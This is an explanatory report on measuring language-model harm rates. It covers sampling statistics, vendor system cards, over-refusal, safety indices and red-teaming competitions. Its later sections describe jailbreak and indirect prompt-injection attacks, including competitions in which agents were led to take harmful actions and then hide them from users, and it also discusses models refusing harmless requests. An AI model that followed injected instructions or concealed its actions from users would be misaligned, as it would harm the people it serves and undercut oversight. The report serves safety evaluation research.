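# Sample-efficient safety evaluation of language models against open-ended adversarial inputs

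## What a safety evaluation of a language model estimates

A safety evaluation of a language model estimates how often the model produces harmful output. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a typed request, called a prompt. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and the models mostly do. But they answer a great many requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query still means one harmful response a day on average.

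Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in system cards, which describe the model's testing and safeguards. Independent testers run their own. Each test requires a response from the target model (the model being evaluated) and a verdict on that response. Obtaining both takes resources, so the number of tests stays small. Three commonly used public prompt sets, StrongREJECT, HarmBench and AdvBench, contain 313, 400 and 520 prompts, respectively. Sample-efficient evaluation means trying to learn more from each test. That requires specifying exactly which quantity the tests should estimate, and published work is often vague about this.

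### The harm rate

The harm rate is the probability that a response is harmful. It has no value until someone fixes a distribution of prompts D, a sampling setting for the model, and a judging rule J that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Write q(c) for the chance that the model's response to one particular prompt c is harmful under J. Then the harm rate is

p = the average of q(c) over prompts c drawn from D.

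The randomness in q(c) comes from how language models generate text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word and samples one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one run and a helpful answer on another.

The quantity p has the same form as the risk of a predictive model, which *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) defines as the model's expected loss over the test distribution. That loss compares a prediction with a correct answer, whereas here the judging rule J has to stand in for the correct answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates J from the criterion people care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a stated policy. Evaluators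 want to know the rate under the criterion but usually observe only the rate under J.

### One request, many numbers

StrongREJECT includes a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Angell and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, responds harmfully to it about twice in 10,000 tries. They also had another model reword the request 25 times, without adding any trick or disguise. One rewording, which asks how xenophobic beliefs can be most potently spread, had an estimated harm probability of 45%. This was the highest of the 25, so it shows how much rewording can change the probability but gives little indication of how much it usually does. The two requests mean nearly the same thing, yet an evaluator who happened to choose the original would have reported a much safer model than one who chose the rewording.

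The result also depends on how many responses the evaluator samples. With the original wording, a single response will almost certainly be harmless, but the chance of at least one harmful response among 10,000 is about 86%. Angell and colleagues made this comparison on the whole prompt set. When they took only the response Llama-3.1-8B produces by always picking the most likely next word, 1.6% of requests got a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of requests got at least one.

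The harm rate averages q(c). The other common figure, ASR@N (ASR stands for attack success rate), is the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. If attempts are independent, it averages 1 − (1 − q(c))^N. Neither figure determines the other. If every prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful response, the harm rate is 1% and 90 attempts succeed on about 60% of prompts, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates. If one prompt in a hundred always gets a harmful response and the rest never do, the harm rate is still 1%, but 90 attempts succeed on only 1% of prompts.

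Chouldechova and colleagues traced a published claim that one attack method was better than another to this confusion. The methods had scored 89% and 31%, but the first score was based on 392 responses per request and the second on only one. When the researchers reran part of the experiment, raising the temperature left the success rate for a single response near 20%, except at the highest settings, but increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

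The judging rule can change the result just as much. If the model answers the xenophobia request with an essay on how prejudice spreads and how schools counter it, keyword matching marks the essay harmful, because it counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. A judge that checks for usable help marks the same essay harmless. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They then read 50 of the responses from one target model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so keyword matching was wrong to count those as successes.

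In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge model assess the same stored responses under twelve differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. Much of this variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set and where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the experiment can't establish which wording was right.

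In all of these cases the model stayed the same. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) concludes that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the elicitation method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling protocol, rather than of the model alone. A rate published without those details is almost impossible to interpret.

### What open-ended input adds

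Unlike an exam, a chatbot open to the public has no fixed list of questions and no answer key. Anyone can type anything, so nobody can list all the prompts, and the evaluator must choose the prompt distribution D. It could be a month of real traffic, a benchmark's requests, or the prompts an attack program generates. Each choice gives a legitimate harm rate, and there is no reason to expect the rates to match.

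Attackers also react to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a jailbreak test in which simulated attackers probe the model, adapt and escalate over a conversation. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.) Later prompts then depend on the model's earlier answers, so two models under the same attack will receive different prompts. The evaluator can no longer hold the prompts fixed, but can still fix the attacker's procedure and budget. The trial unit (one independent test) becomes the whole conversation or attack campaign, and the rate becomes the share of these that end in harm.

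Finally, the model's answer is free text. A harmful response can take any number of forms, so it can't be checked against an answer key as a multiple-choice answer can. A person or a program has to read each response and decide whether it is harmful. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the evaluator must estimate that error too.

### Estimating, comparing, finding

People run these tests for different reasons, and a design that suits one reason can be useless for another.

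Estimating a rate requires prompts that represent D. Finding out which of two models is safer is less demanding in one respect, because an error that affects both models equally does not change their order. In Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek V3 was rated the least safe of six models under all twelve wordings, even though its measured rate nearly tripled from one wording to another. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rates were closer together, changed order depending on the wording. A fair comparison also requires the same prompts or the same attacker for both models, the same number of attempts, and a judge that errs equally often on both.

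Finding failures doesn't require a distribution of inputs. This is often the purpose of red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. Chouldechova and colleagues describe its results as existence proofs, because one harmful response shows that the model can produce it. Developers can act on that without knowing how often it happens. The best prompts for finding failures are those most likely to cause them, which also makes them unsuitable for estimating a failure rate.

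In an invented example, a pool (the full set of candidate prompts) holds 100,000 prompts and has a harm rate of 1%. The chance of a harmful response is 40% for the 2,000 prompts on one risky topic and about 0.2% for the other 98,000. A tester runs 500 tests on each group and sees about 201 harmful responses. The raw share is 20%, twenty times too high, because the risky topic makes up half of the tests but only 2% of the pool. The tester knows these pool shares and can recover the 1% rate by weighting each group's result by its share (0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 1%).

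The general form of this correction weights each result by the prompt's probability under D divided by the probability that the tester would choose it. Kossen and colleagues use weights of this kind for test points that a program picks one after another. The weights work only if the tester chose prompts at random with known probabilities and gave every prompt that could cause harm some chance of being chosen. Hand-picked sets do not meet these conditions. OpenAI built its main benchmark of disallowed content around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns in the card that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The card gives no selection probabilities, so a reader cannot convert the scores into a rate for ordinary use.

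### The simple random sample

The plainest way to estimate p is to draw n prompts independently from D, take one random response to each, apply J, and divide the number of harmful verdicts k by n. The estimate k/n is right on average, and its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and p) is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a harm rate of 1% and 1,000 tests, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. The evaluator expects ten harmful responses but could easily see six or fourteen. An approximate 95% range for the estimate runs from 0.4% to 1.6%, which is wide for a figure that might decide a release. Halving the error takes four times as many tests. To improve on this baseline, a method has to achieve a smaller error with the same number of tests.

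Sampling more responses per prompt makes the estimate more precise only if responses to the same prompt vary. With n prompts and m responses to each, the variance of the estimate is (V + W/m)/n, where V is the variance of q(c) between prompts and W is the average of q(c)(1 − q(c)), the variance within a prompt. Increasing m reduces only the W/m term. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of failure, 100 prompts with ten responses each give as precise an estimate as 1,000 prompts with one response each. If one prompt in a hundred always fails and the others never do, the standard error with 100 prompts is about one percentage point, however many responses are sampled for each.

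Testing each prompt only once is often criticized. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three responses per prompt. This is sensible advice for judging a particular prompt, but it isn't needed for estimating the average over D. A randomly sampled response is harmful with probability q(c), so the random errors average out across prompts. If testing a new prompt takes no more effort than sampling another response, the new prompt is the better choice.

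The standard error formula accounts only for random sampling error. Zhang's judge scored responses to 400 requests, which gives a standard error of at most about 2.4 percentage points at the rates measured for DeepSeek V3. Rewording the judge's instructions moved the result by 24.2 percentage points. A larger sample would have narrowed the error bars around each of the twelve conflicting results, but it would not have resolved the conflict.

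### The model and the deployed system

Developers of commercial chatbots usually add classifiers that read prompts or responses and block some of them. OpenAI ran its disallowed-content tests without these system-level safeguards to measure the model's underlying behaviour, and the card describes the jailbreak test as measuring one layer of protection. The card also reports safety at the lowest available reasoning settings, where the model does the least intermediate work before answering, because most usage happens there.

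The harm rate of a deployed system can differ from that of the model inside it. If a filter caught nine in ten harmful responses and changed nothing else, a model with a 1% harm rate would produce a system with a 0.1% rate, and 1,000 tests would find one harmful response on average instead of ten. In practice attackers also adapt to the filter, so multiplying the model's harm rate by the filter's miss rate does not give the system's rate. Outside testers sometimes evaluate a model with its filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, covers biological capabilities relevant to misuse, measured with OpenAI's biological content filters disabled. Such results show what the model can do but not how much of it would reach a user.

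The methods a tester can use also depend on their access to the model. A tester who can only send text and read the replies can do little more than sample. A tester who has the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can also compute how probable any given response was and alter the model's internal state to make harmful responses more common. Angell and colleagues' method for rare harms requires both. Developers can do both with their own models, but outside testers of closed commercial models usually cannot.

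### The steps in order

With the 1% example filled in, an evaluation runs as follows.

1. Prompts: the evaluator settles on D, say one month of user traffic, and draws 1,000 prompts from it at random. Against an adaptive attacker, the evaluator fixes the attack procedure and its budget instead.
2. Responses: the target model answers each prompt once, at the temperature and reasoning setting that users get, with filters on or off depending on whether the question concerns the system or the model.
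3. Verdicts: a judge marks each response, and raters, who are people making the same decision, check some of the marks.
4. Estimate: ten harmful responses give 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Uneven selection or known judge errors would call for a correction here.
5. Claim: the evaluator says what the estimate supports. "About 1% of responses to last month's prompts were harmful under this rule" follows almost directly. "The model is safe to release" does not. Kaur requires three things of any inference from tests to deployment: enough tests to tell a real difference from noise, test prompts that represent the ones users will send, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. The standard error speaks only to the noise.

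## Fixed prompt sets in system cards and public safety indices

The simplest way to settle the prompt distribution D is to write the prompts before testing starts and give every model the same list. The prompts in such a fixed prompt set stay the same whatever the model answers. Three public sets, AdvBench (2023), HarmBench (2024) and StrongREJECT (2024), gave researchers a shared list of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences. Researchers still use them, often as material for other experiments. Angell and colleagues, for example, sampled 10,000 responses to single StrongREJECT requests. The developers of the leading commercial models now mostly report results on sets they built themselves, which outsiders usually know only from what the system card discloses.

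### OpenAI's GPT-6 cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card dated 7 October, covers the models behind the paid and free versions of ChatGPT. Its main safety tests have the same names as those in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published a month earlier for a more capable model. The Astra card explains how the tests work. Many of the scores for Sol and Luna appear in 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

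The challenging-prompt test, which OpenAI calls its Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. The score is the safe completion rate, the share of conversations in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's policies. This is looser than a refusal rate, since a model can pass by giving a safe answer. In earlier versions of the test, according to OpenAI, an automatic grader checked each response against company policy. The October scores include two for biology and chemistry. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980 on prompts about severe threats, up from 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.971 on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, up from 0.945.

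The Astra card has a static jailbreak test and an adaptive one. The static test is a fixed list of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including OpenAI's automated red-teaming program GPT-Red, wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks that the model refuses. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so a model can't do well on that half merely by having learned one attacker's patterns.

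The adaptive test runs over several turns. OpenAI reports the share of cases in which the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, which is one minus ASR@N, and plots it against n. Sol and Luna did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested. Comparing models at several budgets is more informative than comparing them at one, because the ranking doesn't depend on how many attempts the tester allowed.

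Prompt injection is an attack that inserts instructions to make a model act against the wishes of whoever it is working for. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, the inserted instructions are in third-party material, such as a web page the model reads during a task. OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate both kinds.

| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted | Indirect failures per 10,000 |
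|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% | 21 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% | 287 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% | 420 |

Scores this close to 100% make large differences in failure rate look small. Luna fails about twenty times as often as Sol on direct attacks, although their scores are 99.79% and 99.99%. Sol's and Astra's failure rates on indirect attacks differ by a factor of about fourteen, but the Astra figures come from the September card, and OpenAI warns that graders and datasets change between cards.

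OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the static jailbreak scores in the Astra card, but does not state in its test descriptions how many prompts each test uses. A reader can roughly estimate the number from the interval. A score of 98%, give or take one percentage point, implies about 1.96² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 750 independent prompts. A score of 99.99% reported without an interval does not allow this estimate. It could come from one failure in 10,000 attacks or from ten in 100,000, and the second would be much firmer evidence.

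### Sets made from past failures

OpenAI made both the Production Benchmarks and the static jailbreak prompts by looking for cases that its earlier models got wrong, which biases any comparison with those models.

Suppose an older and a newer model are equally safe, each failing independently on 10% of a pool of 10,000 prompts. If a tester makes a benchmark of the 1,000 prompts on which the older model failed, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 90%. Models from the same developer probably share many weaknesses, which would make this false gap smaller, but it would disappear only if they failed on exactly the same prompts.

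OpenAI acknowledges that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol on the static jailbreaks are to be expected, because the attackers designed the prompts to break earlier models. But readers can't tell from the card how much of Astra's lead comes from better training and how much from the choice of prompts. Keeping one attacker out of training doesn't help with this, because it only addresses memorized attacks. The multi-turn test is less exposed to this bias because its attackers start afresh against each model, so Astra's improvement there is better evidence that the model is more robust.

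### Anthropic's and Google's cards

Anthropic tests its models on single harmful requests and measures the share of responses that are harmless. It separately measures how often the models refuse harmless requests, and it also tests multi-turn conversations. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76%, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The opening summaries of its more recent cards describe the results in words. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high harmless response rates on single-turn requests and one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the results as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

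Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, so the results don't describe the product most people use. The same is true of OpenAI's tests, which leave out the company's system-level safeguards.

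The arrangement continues in the version that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it concerns biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A harm rate for Fable as people use it would have to count those answers too.

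Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with red teaming by specialist teams. It reports content safety and advanced capabilities separately in its Gemini documentation, according to Business Standard.

The published percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because each company chose its own prompts, policies and judges. A model that scores 98% on a hard set may be safer than one that scores 99% on an easy set. Companies can avoid this problem by running their tests on each other's models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety evaluations on the other's public models, an exercise that OpenAI (2025) called the first of its kind. Both companies' models were then scored on the same tests, although each test still reflected the priorities of the company that wrote it.

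### Saturation

A prompt set is saturated when current models pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its older Standard evaluations had become saturated. It has also dropped two prompt-injection tests for the same reason, and now describes its test of direct attacks as saturated.

High scores also raise the suspicion that a test was never very hard. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI card, argues that GPT-5.4-Thinking's score of 99.8% on one test was far too high for the test to be realistic. The next model, GPT-5.5, scored 96.3%, which means the failure rate rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. That drop in score is a reason to keep a saturated set, since it can still show deterioration even though it has little room left to show improvement.

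Replacing or even adjusting a saturated set makes the new scores hard to compare with the old ones. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model had an overall harmless response rate of 97.84%, which was 1.4 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. Since earlier cards, Anthropic had added a test category for illegal and controlled substances, split self-harm and disordered eating into two evaluations, and merged two child-safety categories. Such changes can move an overall average even when the model stays the same. If a model scores 99% in each of five categories and a tester adds a sixth where it scores 93%, the average drops to 98%. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is sound only if both models' averages cover the same categories.

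OpenAI addresses this by publishing fresh scores for older models alongside those for the new one and warning readers against comparing scores across cards. This mostly works, but the older models can change too, because OpenAI uses their latest versions, which may differ from the ones it tested at launch. In August 2026, two releases of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once, and OpenAI had to tell them apart by month. A baseline labelled "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either unless the card gives the date.

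### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a set of harmful prompts, but it would be useless. Measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, requires a second set, made up of harmless prompts that ideally look suspicious.

Since before the GPT-6 models, OpenAI's automatic grader has checked both whether the model produced unsafe output and whether it complied with a benign request. In the Astra card, OpenAI plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and reports a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning an improvement on one measure without a loss on the other. This is much better evidence than a rise in refusals alone, because a developer can always increase refusals by making the model more cautious, which would lower its helpfulness on legitimate requests.

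Filters can also refuse too much. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic maintains that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the drop in blocks isn't enough to confirm this. Blocks could have fallen because the filter stopped blocking harmless requests, because it started missing harmful ones, or because users asked for different things. Finding out which requires checking a sample of both blocked and allowed requests.

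### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched an index on 1 December 2026 that puts both measurements into a single public score. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes its five component evaluations. Four build on public ones: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA (OR-Bench tests for over-refusal). The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and tests whether a model still refuses under common adversarial techniques.

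The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Artificial Analysis gives the first share more weight, citing the severity of the harms. Both kinds of request come from the same areas of harm, so a model can't do well by refusing everything that mentions, say, a pathogen.

The extra weight an index gives to refusing harmful requests can decide which model ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals get two thirds of the weight in an average, B leads by 91.7 to 89.3. If they get nine tenths, A leads by 96.1 to 90.5. The right weight depends on how many lost answers a prevented harm is worth, which no experiment can settle. A hospital and a children's homework service would probably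 want different weights, so readers with a particular use in mind are better off looking at the two percentages separately.

Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. The first version covers offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This narrow scope is a sensible starting point for measurement, because in Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions changed the harm rate far less for chemical and biological requests than for copyright ones. However, a model could score well while handling the omitted areas badly. Artificial Analysis plans to add some of them later.

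Some of the industry partners that helped choose the harms, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, also develop models. The choice may still be sound, but their involvement is a reason to want the wider version.

The index tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints (the online services through which customers send requests), with whatever filters the developer applies there. It runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, on local machines with no safety classifiers. Artificial Analysis explains that it is simulating a motivated actor. The different treatment is reasonable for that purpose, because someone who wants help with a weapon can run an open model without a filter but can't switch off the filter on a closed one.

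For other purposes, the comparison is lopsided. Suppose a closed model and an open one both give harmful answers to 10% of the test requests, and the closed model's filter catches 80% of those answers. The index would record failure rates of 2% and 10%. A bank choosing between them might well put its own filter in front of the open model, and then the 10% figure wouldn't apply. The two rates also don't show which developer trained its model better.

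### Single prompts and whole conversations

On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published a paper criticizing much of this practice. According to Business Standard, its two main complaints are about refusal rates and single-prompt tests.

Critics object to refusal rates because refusing is sometimes the wrong response. If a person says they are thinking of suicide, a model that declines to talk about it raises its refusal rate but may leave the person worse off, since they may need sympathy and directions to human help. Similarly, a model that would refuse to carry out a cyberattack should still explain how to defend against it.

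Single-prompt tests are criticized for missing harm that appears only over a conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a romance scam in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent by itself. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to what the target model says. The target fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

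Business Standard reports no figures from the paper on how often models pass single-prompt tests and then fail in conversation. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of open-weight models, offers some support. It found multi-turn jailbreaks highly effective against every model it tested. OpenAI evidently sees the problem too, since its Astra card includes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

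Testers can address the criticism of refusal rates by keeping the fixed prompts and changing what the judge looks for, which is roughly what OpenAI did when it adopted safe completion. Fixed sets can also address the criticism of single prompts, because a fixed prompt can contain a whole conversation up to the last message, with the target model writing only the final reply. But because the target model didn't write the earlier replies, the test can put it in a situation it would never have reached, such as a later stage of the romance scam when it would have stopped at the second message.

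Testing with a simulated user avoids this, but it measures a different quantity. If a model has a 1% chance of a bad response at each turn, independently, it fails in 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of twenty-turn conversations under Anthropic's rule. A developer that switched from testing single responses to testing conversations would therefore appear to have made its model far worse. Developers need to report the number of turns with conversation results, just as they need to report N with ASR@N.

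Simulated conversations also require more responses per test. With 1,000 responses from the target model, a tester can run either 1,000 single prompts or fifty twenty-turn conversations. At a failure rate of 18%, fifty conversations give a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points.

### What fixed sets are good for

Fixed prompt sets take few resources to run, are easy to repeat, and are particularly efficient for comparing two versions of a model. When both versions answer the same prompts, prompt difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference between them.

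Suppose that on the same 1,000 prompts the old version fails 30 times and the new one 20 times, and that 15 of the prompts make both fail. The estimated difference in failure rates then depends only on the 20 prompts where the results differ, of which the old version failed 15 and the new one five. The standard error of the one-point difference is √(20 − 10²/1,000)/1,000, or about 0.45 percentage points. With a separate random sample of 1,000 prompts for each version, it would be about 0.70 points, and matching the precision of the shared set would take about 2.4 times as many prompts. An adaptive attacker mostly removes this advantage because each version receives different messages.

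This makes fixed sets well suited to regression testing, or rerunning old tests to see whether a new version has broken something. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks from previous testing periods. New versions do sometimes get worse. Before the November release of the models in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI noticed that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

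But a fixed prompt set becomes less useful with reuse. Developers fix the failures it reveals, and the prompts may end up in training data, so the score rises faster than safety does. Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason. A tester can keep part of the set unchanged and replace the rest with each release. If a model does much better on the old prompts than on new ones of similar difficulty, it has probably learned the old prompts.

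## Red teaming by people, competitions and automated attackers

Red teaming stays useful with reuse better than a fixed prompt set does, because the attacker writes new inputs for each model. The attacker may be an expert, a member of the public competing for a prize, or a program. Each can find failures that a fixed set misses, but the results depend on the attacker's effort, the feedback available, and when the attack stopped.

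### Experts

An expert red teamer specializes in a field of harm, such as biological weapons, and talks with the target model about it. The expert judges how dangerous each reply is, then decides what to ask next. Testing usually stops when time runs out, and Clarke (2026) notes in *Beyond manual red teaming* that experts sometimes get as little as ten hours to explore an entire area of misuse. Experts tend to produce a qualitative assessment rather than a rate. Their results are hard to repeat on another model because two experts who start from the same question can soon be having very different conversations.

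Clarke works for Faculty, a company that built a program called ARES to widen the search. ARES writes opening questions, conducts the conversations and scores them, and the expert reviews the results. Seven biology experts tested two open models, using ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another. They held a median of five conversations per session in the chat window, some up to 50 messages long, and generated hundreds with ARES.

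They also gave the models higher risk scores when they used ARES, although only the scores for willingness to help rose significantly on both models. Some increase is likely even if the model behaves the same in both sessions, because someone who looks through hundreds of conversations is more likely to find a very bad one. A higher score from a longer search is therefore weak evidence that a model is more dangerous.

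People can still find failures that automated attacks miss. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack models over several turns, using requests from HarmBench. These attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the requests, against defences whose developers had reported success rates below 10% for automated single-turn attacks. Both the attacker and the number of turns changed, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from human skill.

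### Competitions

In a competition, anyone can attack the models, and the organizers reward successful attacks. Participants see how a model responds, adjust their attacks and try again until the competition closes. The US standards agency NIST favours this format because real adversaries also keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular defences. Competitions usually report the success rate per attempt.

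Gray Swan, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, runs the best-known series of red-teaming competitions on its Arena platform. Developers have started to include these competitions in their testing. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the Arena's prompt-injection competition and an automated attacker made by Gray Swan.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site that opened on 1 December 2026, reports the results of a challenge held from 16 to 27 November. Of the 4,508 red teamers who took part, 1,179 (26%) achieved at least one break (a successful attack). There were 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. Participants attacked 26 models, and in Gray Swan's comparison of 24 of them, break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

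Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt. A conversation with nine failed messages and a successful tenth adds one break and ten attempts, so the break rate per conversation would be higher than the 2.8% per attempt. About three quarters of participants never broke anything, and the rest averaged 133 breaks each, so the 2.8% doesn't describe a typical participant either.

### What counts as an attempt

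*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a three-week Arena competition from late 2025, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In each scenario, an AI agent had an ordinary task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages, and the participant controlled one piece of outside text that the agent would read. The participant tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action and then hide this from the user in its final reply.

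A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the reply for concealment. Both ran only if the participant chose to submit the attack after seeing the agent's response. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Successes made up 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. They report the 3.2% figure, which counts an attack as a failure if it worked but nobody submitted it.

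The concealment requirement also lowers the attack success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment test, so the success rate was 8.5%. A bank worried about unauthorized transfers would probably care more about the 16%, because it loses the money whether or not the agent reports the transfer.

The same data support several other figures:

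| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 35.1% | 100% |
| Success rate when re-running attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

All three measures put Opus ahead, but Gemini's rate is 17 times Opus's on the first and less than three times Opus's on the second. Counting scenarios broken at least once makes a model look worse the more people attack it. Counting successes per attempt avoids that, but the result depends on what participants do after their first success. Suppose someone needs 100 messages to find an attack that works. If they stop there, the model's rate is 1%. If they send another 100 slight variations and half of them succeed, the rate rises to about 25%.

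This doesn't seem to have distorted the late-2025 results badly. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so ending the competition somewhat earlier or later would have made little difference. Several curves steepened partway through, possibly because participants had found an effective attack and started reusing it. Dziemian and colleagues also found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across models and scenarios, and four of these families each came from a single person. The number of independent ideas can therefore be far smaller than the number of messages, even when there are millions of messages.

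To make the comparison between models fair, the organizers replaced the models' names with random ones so that participants could not target a particular developer. Most models also faced a similar number of people, between 130 and 160. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in deployment, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker often lacks.

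### From competition attacks to private benchmarks

The tracker also uses attacks collected in the Arena to test new models. It has 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This should keep the benchmarks useful for longer than public prompt sets, but outsiders can't check whether the requests are harmful or whether the judge classified the responses correctly.

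Readers therefore have to put more trust in the tester. Gray Swan (2026) states in its launch announcement that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. It also runs private evaluations for AI labs and developed 12 of the benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes its own models. There is at least no obvious sign of favouritism, since NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in November.

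A benchmark built from successful attacks produces much higher success rates than the competition that supplied them. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants made 1.8 million attacks and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3%. The organizers then built a benchmark from these attacks, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all the agents they tested. The rate rose because the organizers had left out most of the failures, not because the agents had become more vulnerable.

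A benchmark's results also depend on which models its attacks originally broke. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks from the late-2025 competition against all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus. Most of the 2,679 attacks had originally broken less robust models. A benchmark with more attacks that had broken Opus would have shown a higher attack success rate against every model, but the increase would have varied by model.

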